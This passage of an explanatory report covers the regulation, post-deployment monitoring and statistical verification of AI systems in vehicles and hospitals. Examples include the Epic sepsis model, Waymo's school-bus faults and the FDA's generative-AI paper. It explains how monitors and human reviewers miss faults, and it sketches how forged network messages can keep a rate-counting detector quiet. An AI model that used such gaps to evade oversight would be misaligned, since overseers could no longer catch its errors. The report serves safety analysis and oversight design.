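A safety case can also fail because its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and that the safety case missed serious dangers.

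Using both fixed tests and safety cases seems best. Fixed tests can set a minimum for things that are easy to measure, such as stopping for a pedestrian on a wet night, and a safety case can cover situations that have no test. Regulators will also need to publish enough about the cases they reject for outsiders to judge how strict the regulators are.

The details are still changing. UNECE's experts were due to consider revised guidance in September 2026, according to its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The agenda for a December meeting in The Hague, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes reports on the safety-case and monitoring provisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

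### The US relies on advice and crash reports

NHTSA publishes cybersecurity advice for carmakers, last updated in 2022. It recommends measures such as separating critical parts of the network and restricting diagnostic access, but a carmaker can legally ignore it. The main legal pressure comes from recalls, because a manufacturer has to fix a security flaw that makes a car unsafe, as with the Jeeps in 2015.

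The Alliance's letter mentions a proposed cybersecurity standard numbered 131. That number already belongs to a standard for school bus warning devices, so the number is probably a mistake.

NHTSA gets its information on automated driving mainly through a standing order that requires companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Companies must report serious crashes within days of learning about them. The current version, in force since June 2025, no longer requires monthly reports from companies with no crashes, duplicate reports of the same crash, or reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up.

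From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 assistance, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Follow-up with the companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. But the order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't require a report if an attacker takes over an entertainment system and nobody crashes. Regulation 155, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report on new attacks.

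NHTSA plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent rule. In March 2026 it also began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. These requirements must by law be objective, so the US may end up with the fixed tests that the UN rules mostly avoid.

A manufacturer needs NHTSA's approval before it can sell a vehicle that doesn't meet existing standards, such as one without a steering wheel. NHTSA can now grant an exemption for a small, slow service at first and widen it as the system improves. This is fairly close to approving the system's intended function step by step, but a car that meets the existing standards doesn't need an exemption.

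### The Commerce Department's rule on suppliers

The US has one binding rule about software in connected cars. In January 2025, the Commerce Department banned certain software with links to China or Russia from passenger vehicles, starting with model year 2027. The ban covers software for automated driving and for the systems that connect a car to the outside world. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Software written before 17 March 2026 is exempt if no company covered by the ban maintains or changes it after that date.

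The rule restricts software based on who supplies it, regardless of what the software can access. It would ban a Chinese company's connectivity program even if the program ran in a sandbox with no route to any critical function, while an American company's program could comply even with a direct route to the brakes.

Looking at the supplier makes sense because a company that provides a car's driving software also writes its updates, and those updates will pass the signature check. If a hostile government forced the company to send a harmful update, a gateway would do little to stop it, because the driving software needs access to the steering and brakes. But the ban doesn't prevent honest mistakes by permitted suppliers. The Bluetooth software behind PerfektBlue came from OpenSynergy, a German company, and the Jeep that researchers took over in 2015 was an American model.

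## What can monitoring after deployment detect, and what does it miss?

Monitoring can detect unusual connections, forbidden actions and frequent faults. It is much worse at detecting rare mistakes that look like normal work, such as a plausible but wrong dose. Even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms, and the people who check its alarms can become tired or trust the AI too much.

### Traffic, actions and results

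Hospitals and carmakers can monitor network traffic, the AI system's actions, and the results for patients or road users:

| What they monitor | Data | Usual delay before a fault shows | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which machines communicate, when and how much | Seconds or minutes | A wrong dose sent over a permitted connection |
| Actions | Records opened, orders placed, commands sent | Seconds if a rule covers the fault, otherwise days or weeks | A normal-looking order for the wrong patient |
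| Results | Illness, deaths, crashes, traffic violations | Weeks to years | Harm that nobody records or connects to the software |

The simplest way to monitor traffic is with fixed rules, such as an alarm for any connection that isn't on a device's allowlist. Anomaly detection learns a baseline from past traffic and flags large departures from it. Medical devices behave predictably, though oddly compared with office computers. Preuveneers told Help Net Security that hospitals should learn a separate baseline for each class of medical device, or even for each device.

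An anomaly detector can't distinguish an attack from a faulty device or a planned overnight update. Preuveneers therefore wants a person to review anything new and the detector to learn from the decision. This reduces false alarms, but if the reviewer wrongly accepts an attacker's connection, the detector will learn to ignore it. The detector also misses attacks in traffic it doesn't receive. Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that large parts of hospital networks are invisible to monitoring.

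A detector in a car can count messages on the network. Suppose the wheel-speed message normally appears 100 times a second. An attacker who adds forged copies might double that rate, which the detector could notice almost at once. But if the attacker first forces the real sensor unit off the network, the forged messages can keep the rate normal, so a detector that only counts messages could miss them.

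If a log records an agent's tasks as well as its actions, a rule can flag an agent that opens one patient's record while working on another's. The log should also show whether a clinician or the model wrote each note. Preuveneers warns that an invented sentence can look like a plausible clinical note, and that staff may copy it from one record to the next.

Staff can find faults that no rule covers only by reading the log. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one in 2,000 is wrong, and staff read a random 1% of the log. The agent makes five mistakes a day, but staff come across one only every 20 days on average.

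### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's data or performance. A hospital can look for it by tracking the software's inputs, such as patients' ages, or its outputs, such as the share of scans it flags.

Suppose a program normally flags 10% of the 200 scans a hospital takes each day. Chance alone makes the daily figure vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the hospital sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, the alarm will go off when more than about 16% of a day's scans are flagged. A jump to 20% would show within a day, but a rise to 12% would usually show only after the hospital had averaged about ten days of scans.

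Monitoring statistics can't show whether the program got worse or the patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of those patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

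To find out whether the software has become less accurate, the hospital needs to know what happened to the patients. Detecting a decline can take a long time when errors are rare. If an agent places 500 orders a day and one in 5,000 causes serious harm, there will be about one case every ten days. Three cases may take a month or more to occur, and different doctors may treat them without noticing the connection.

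### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless actions, but fewer than one alarm in 100 is real because harmful actions are so rare.

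If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs about 84 hours of review a day, or 14 people working six hours each, including at weekends. Each person would check about 72 alarms a day and find a real one every day and a half. If they get bored and dismiss a third of the real alarms, they will catch only six of the ten harmful actions.

Automatic shut-off avoids the staffing problem, but a system that shut down for ten minutes after each alarm would hardly ever run, because alarms would occur every 86 seconds on average. Blocking only the flagged action is less drastic, but it still stops about 1,000 harmless actions a day. Blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about 111 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That assumption is easy to accept for unlocking a moving car's doors, but much harder for urgent drug orders.

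A lower false-alarm rate helps a lot:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

Monitoring fewer actions may be easier. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are medication orders, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones. If the hospital uses the original detector only on medication orders, it will get about seven true alarms and ten false ones, which one person could check in an hour and a half. The detector would miss the two harmful actions that aren't medication orders, so the hospital would need other protection against those.

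An automatic rule can also require several alarms before it acts. If 1,000 agents share the work, each raises about one false alarm a day. The hospital could suspend any agent that raises five in an hour. If false alarms were independent, the chance of a given agent reaching five in a given hour would be about one in a billion. In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, for example after an update. The rule would also not suspend an agent that makes a single fatal mistake.

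The hospital can't easily confirm that the detector catches 90% of harmful actions, because missed actions raise no alarm. In this example, the detector misses only one harmful action a day, among about 999,000 unflagged actions, so checking a random sample would almost never find it. A better method is to plant known harmful actions in a test copy of the system and count how many the detector catches.

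### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk. Epic Systems, which makes patient record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's AUC as 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is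 perfect.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other tests of the same version gave AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two emergency departments, where it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

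The original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to be useful. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this problem. Each hospital can adjust the new version using its own past data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the versions in about 227,000 hospital stays at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background:

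| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

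The comparison also left out some patients with sepsis because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The study does not show whether the new version saves lives.

A model's alerts can also affect the patient results that hospitals use to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can then make the alert look correct. The share of patients counted as having sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, so this probably didn't distort the comparison between versions much.

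The Michigan evaluation appeared three years after the model's release, and many hospitals were slow to act on the findings. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past school buses too early after stopping or slowing for them.

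Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

| Date | Event |
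|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | The first known violation from this fault occurs |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall report |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an investigation into whether the fix worked |

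Waymo says its own monitoring detected one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September, but its engineers identified the fault only in October, while analysing a rise in such events. Others detected the problem separately. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the regulator acted on a media report about a car in Atlanta. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations there.

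Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known school bus violation. That is fairly quick for a vehicle recall, but the cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

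Monitoring traffic on the car's internal network would not have revealed that the car passed a bus illegally, because the driving software sent valid commands over permitted connections. A distance check might also have missed it, since a car can pass a bus illegally without coming close to anyone.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 19 by late November 2025, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo reassured the district on 5 November. Those five don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 23 by late January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case on 25 March.

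NHTSA's new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and police can issue a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation. As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA had not decided whether the fix was adequate.

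### When should an operator stop?

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until it could ensure they obeyed the law. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if it has proof that its software breaks traffic laws. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

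Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when its cars had trouble with construction zones. According to its recall report to NHTSA (2026), it restricted motorway driving until it could find and address the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June.

An operator should decide on such limits before a fault appears, when it is under less commercial pressure. A taxi operator could agree to avoid a district's school bus routes during school hours after two confirmed violations in a month, which would leave most of its service running. A hospital could turn off an agent's ability to draft drug orders but let it keep booking appointments.

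### Clinicians who approve suggestions

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to approve an AI system's suggestions. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes this check less effective.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the errors, even though all had training in using AI. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it directly tested whether doctors notice bad advice.

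Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI assistance in Poland, and found that doctors detected growths in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

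Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people see so many false alarms that they start ignoring real ones. The 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case show why this is a risk, but they don't measure how many real alerts staff ignored, only the workload.

Better AI can make human review less useful. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders, ten are wrong, and the doctor catches seven, so three wrong orders get through. A better agent makes one mistake in 1,000, but the doctor now pays less attention and catches only 30% of mistakes, so on average 0.7 wrong orders get through. Patients are safer because the agent improved, but the hospital would be wrong to treat the doctor's approval as strong protection.

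A hospital can measure how often a reviewer catches errors by adding known errors to the drafts they review. If a doctor approves 15 out of 50 planted errors, the doctor's catch rate is 70%. The software must stop the planted orders from reaching a patient.

### Safety drivers and remote operators

A safety driver sits in an automated car and takes over when necessary. This is hard because the driver may have nothing to do for hours and then need to react at once. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during a two-second delay. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

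Remote operators usually answer the car's questions rather than steer it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, describes one operator's mistake in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

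This was a different fault from the one Waymo had fixed in November. A reviewer could have distinguished the two from a log of the car's queries and the agent's answers, but not from a count of violations alone.

Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. The remote agent had less excuse, because the car's query was specifically about the signals, but it is unclear how good the agent's view was.

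Waymo could reduce the risk by asking a second agent before a car passes a possible school bus. It could also make the car wait a minute or two when there is any doubt, since the delay usually does little harm and a wrong answer could kill a child.

### The case for keeping people

People can respond to situations that nobody planned for. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An automatic system could also make the call, but it might struggle to answer the dispatcher's questions or judge where the car should go.

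People also tend to make different mistakes than the software does. A nurse can see that a patient with a high sepsis score looks well, or notice that a patient with a low score is getting worse. This advantage mostly disappears if the reviewer sees only the AI's summary. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses and team discussions to separate real sepsis alerts from false ones.

Hospitals and carmakers should therefore keep people in the process, but give them fewer decisions, enough time and their own information. A pharmacist who checks 20 unusual orders against the full patient record will probably catch more mistakes than a doctor who clicks "approve" 300 times. Checks that must work within a second need to be automated.

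### Who holds the data?

Monitoring can detect a fault without the regulator learning about it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

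Cruise had video of the dragging and knew about it by the next morning, but left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees played the video for officials without pointing out the dragging, and that connection problems interrupted some showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

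Reporting duties help only if companies report honestly and the rules cover the event. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, for example, wouldn't normally cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The cameras on Austin's school buses were valuable because Waymo didn't control them. But they recorded only what happened near a bus, while Waymo had data from its whole fleet.

In healthcare, when an AI agent runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may hold its logs while the hospital knows what happened to the patients, so neither can properly investigate a wrong order alone. The hospital can ask in its contract for a copy of the logs and store it where the supplier can't change it. Hospitals can also compare results without sharing patient records. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system analysed its own data, and the researchers combined only the results.

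### When the supplier updates the model

A model update can make a monitoring baseline useless. Suppose a supplier replaces the language model behind a hospital's agent, and the new model opens eight records per task instead of five. The hospital's detector may raise hundreds of alarms even if the agent is working properly. If staff then retrain the detector on the new behaviour, it may classify any faults in that behaviour as normal.

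The update might also trigger no alarms. The new model could open the same number of records and place the same number of orders, but choose the wrong dose more often. An audit of settings, like the one Maiti's agent does, wouldn't find this either, because the hospital's settings haven't changed.

Alert thresholds can also become wrong. One health system needed a threshold of 14 for version 2 of the Epic model to catch 60% of cases, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold, or kept its old one after an update, could get far too many alerts or miss many patients.

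The hospital needs to know when the model changes, so each log entry should include the model's version. The hospital can also ask the supplier for advance notice and the right to keep the old version for a while. Both versions can then run on the same cases, with only the old one allowed to act. If they disagree on 40 of 2,000 orders, a pharmacist can check those 40 before the hospital switches.

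Running both versions won't reveal mistakes that they share. The comparison is also harder to make in a car, because the old software's driving changes what happens next, and engineers can't be sure what would have happened with the new software in control. A carmaker can instead release the update to a small part of its fleet and compare the results with the rest. If the update causes one illegal pass in every 1,000 encounters with school buses, 50 cars that each meet two buses a day would produce one about every ten days. The carmaker would therefore have to wait several weeks before it could rely on a good result.

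## How can behaviour be checked against an intended function that cannot be fully written down?

Nobody can completely check behaviour against a function that cannot be fully written down. Developers and operators can narrow the function, test the software on samples of its work, block its most dangerous actions or make a person responsible for the result. Each of these measures reduces the risk but leaves some harmful behaviour undetected.

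### The specification problem

A system can obey every access limit and rule and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to prepare discharge papers for an 84-year-old woman. The agent opens only her record, lists the right drugs at the right doses and books a follow-up appointment. A nurse's note from the day before mentions that her husband, who always sorted her tablets, has just died. A good nurse would arrange help at home, but the agent doesn't, and a week later the woman takes two days' tablets at once.

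Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a legal spot, at a safe distance from every other vehicle, and unlocks the door. The passenger is blind, and his destination is across a six-lane road with no crossing nearby.

After either event, someone could easily write a rule to prevent a repeat, but the next failure will probably involve something else. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million combinations, and a medical record contains far more than 20 facts.

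When there are too many situations to test, testers can take a sample, but they still need to know the right answer for each case in it. A program can check that a list is sorted, but there is no such test for a discharge plan, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether a plan is right.

The FDA says the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks.

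### ISO 21448 and its four areas

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the vehicle standard for harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. For example, an emergency braking system may miss a pedestrian because low sun is reflecting off a wet road, even though the camera and software are working normally. Under the standard, the glare is a triggering condition because it exposes an existing weakness.

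The weakness can be in the system's performance, as with the glare, or in its specification. If the engineers never considered a person lying in the road, the system may fail to brake for one even though it meets every written requirement.

The standard divides driving situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: engineers know that low sun can hide a pedestrian |
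| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car copes with a carnival float that nobody planned for | Area 3: the car would fail to detect a person carrying a large mirror, but nobody has thought of it |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For known hazards, they can improve the system or restrict where it operates, and then test the result. They look for unknown hazards by driving on real roads, simulating unusual situations and studying crashes. Waymo, for example, discovered its school bus fault on real roads. Once engineers discover a hazard, they can deal with it as a known one.

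The standard requires a carmaker to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to prove that no unknown hazards remain, which nobody can do. This works fairly well for collisions, because everyone agrees that a collision is bad. It might not help the blind passenger, because engineers who look for collisions could record his journey as a success.

### What a clean record can prove

Statistics can limit how often unknown hazards cause harm, even if nobody knows what they are. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

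- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If a program handles 300 cases without a serious error, its rate of serious errors is probably below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing an error.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

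Even one death makes the task much longer:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Commercial fleets have made these distances realistic. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and later that year its cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate it would reach 275 million in early 2027, and it may already have done so if its fleet has grown. But its record includes at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo car didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate in RAND's calculation also counts deaths regardless of fault.

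Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can compare injury rates sooner. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have. This is encouraging, although the analysis came from the company itself.

### Why the bound lapses

The 3/n bound applies only to the software and conditions in the trials. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault into cars that had already driven many millions of miles, so driving those miles couldn't have revealed it. After a small update, engineers may have good reasons to think most of the old evidence still applies. But they have to argue this for each update, because it doesn't follow from the bound.

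An average over all conditions can also hide the danger in one of them. If 1% of 275 million clean miles were in snow, the company has only 2.75 million miles of evidence about snow. The bound for snow is about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times weaker than the overall bound.

For a hospital, the time needed to judge each trial may be a bigger obstacle. To show that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases, clinicians would need to examine 30,000 cases and find no such error. At ten minutes a case, this takes 5,000 hours. The bound also covers only the failures that reviewers recognise. A reviewer who doesn't know about the husband's death would mark the discharge papers as correct.

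### FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is considering whether to assess generative AI more like a doctor than like ordinary software. It asks for public comments on this and other ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. The document is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

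The paper rates risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, through directing someone's action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The consultancy Innolitics reports the agency's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

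| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a person's action | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its rating. Software for patients may get a higher rating than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

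#### Testing competence

Medical schools test students' knowledge and reasoning, supervise their practice and then keep assessing them at work as doctors, instead of testing them on every patient they might meet. Under the FDA's proposal, a manufacturer would similarly test a device in the laboratory, confirm the results in clinical conditions and monitor the device after sale. The manufacturer would test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because results for the underlying language model alone could be misleading.

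The laboratory tests would cover up to four groups of skills:

- **Safety:** The device should recognise emergencies, stay within its intended scope and admit uncertainty. Missing an emergency is a failure, but so is sending everyone to hospital.
- **Clinical proficiency:** It should know current guidelines, ask useful questions, calculate doses and communicate clearly.
- **Generalisability:** It should perform consistently on repeated runs, with reworded questions and with different groups of patients.
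- **Agentic skills:** An agent should plan within its limits, notice when a tool makes an error and get a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

The paper suggests five methods for clinical confirmation. A manufacturer could run the device on past patient data, record its outputs during real care without showing them to staff (shadow deployment), use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, or carry out a prospective study, though not every device would need one.

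All of these methods need a standard for judging open-ended answers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the FDA is considering using either a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. Either would give testers a basis for comparison when there is no answer key. But if most doctors would overlook the nurse's note, a device that overlooks it would meet the standard of ordinary practice.

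In medical device development, manufacturers derive the pass mark for a test from written requirements. Lenz (2026), a regulatory expert at a law firm, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for generative AI, and argues that this question should come first. The objection is hard to answer because a competence test can replace an exhaustive list of cases, but someone still has to decide what counts as competent.

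#### Models that someone else updates

Many devices will rely on a language model from another company, and that company may change the model without the device manufacturer's agreement. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls.

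Innolitics has suggested repeating a fixed test every night. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, a test of 500 cases would produce about 20 errors instead of 10, and staff would probably notice. They would almost certainly not notice a rise in serious errors from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

The agency also proposes voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would confidentially describe its model's training data, known failures and safeguards to the FDA. Device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications, which would help those who can't get such information themselves. But the paper acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose it.

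#### AI agents

The paper discusses agents that plan several steps and use tools, but proposes no separate rules for them. According to Covington, the FDA asks whether agents that count as medical devices need extra testing and oversight. An agent that writes discharge papers may not count as a medical device.

Formal FDA guidance may be years away, as it was after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, has said to expect both broad guidance on generative AI and narrower guidance on particular topics.

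### What the comments say

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the position of businesses that include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the position of provider groups. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology and AdvaMed, which represents device companies,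 had already disagreed after an FDA meeting in November 2024.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce | Test specific tasks, not general "competency", and publish objective criteria for rating risk |
| Provider groups | Hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because they are best equipped to evaluate their products |
| Innolitics | Require less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards |
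| AdvaMed (2025) | The FDA's existing powers are sufficient |
| American College of Radiology (2025) | The FDA needs to update its approval routes |

The dispute over "competency" is partly about the word itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to test whether a device can gather information, suggest treatments and recognise when a patient needs more help, and the FDA's list includes much the same skills. They differ more on what passing would mean. The Chamber worries that the word implies a general ability like a person's. This concern is reasonable, because a hospital that read the word that way might give the device tasks it had not been tested on.

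The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose today, but the FDA's two axes could already allow for this difference.

### Less evidence before sale?

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring continues after updates and can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it earns its money from companies that want their devices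 authorised.

The 3/n bound shows the risk patients would be accepting. If a device handles 300 test cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be 1%. If 100,000 patients then used it in the first month, that rate would affect 1,000 of them. After 3,000 test cases without a serious error, the bound falls to 0.1%, or 100 patients.

If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, the device has about a 22% chance of passing the smaller test but almost no chance of passing the larger one. If clinicians review a random 1% of its outputs after release, they will need about 200 reviews on average to find the first serious error. By then, about 20,000 patients will have used the device and about 100 of them will have received a serious error.

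A gradual release would reduce the harm. If the manufacturer first limited the device to 2,000 patients and had clinicians review every output, the clinicians could find most of the roughly ten serious errors before the device reached anyone else. They could also correct errors before those errors affected care.

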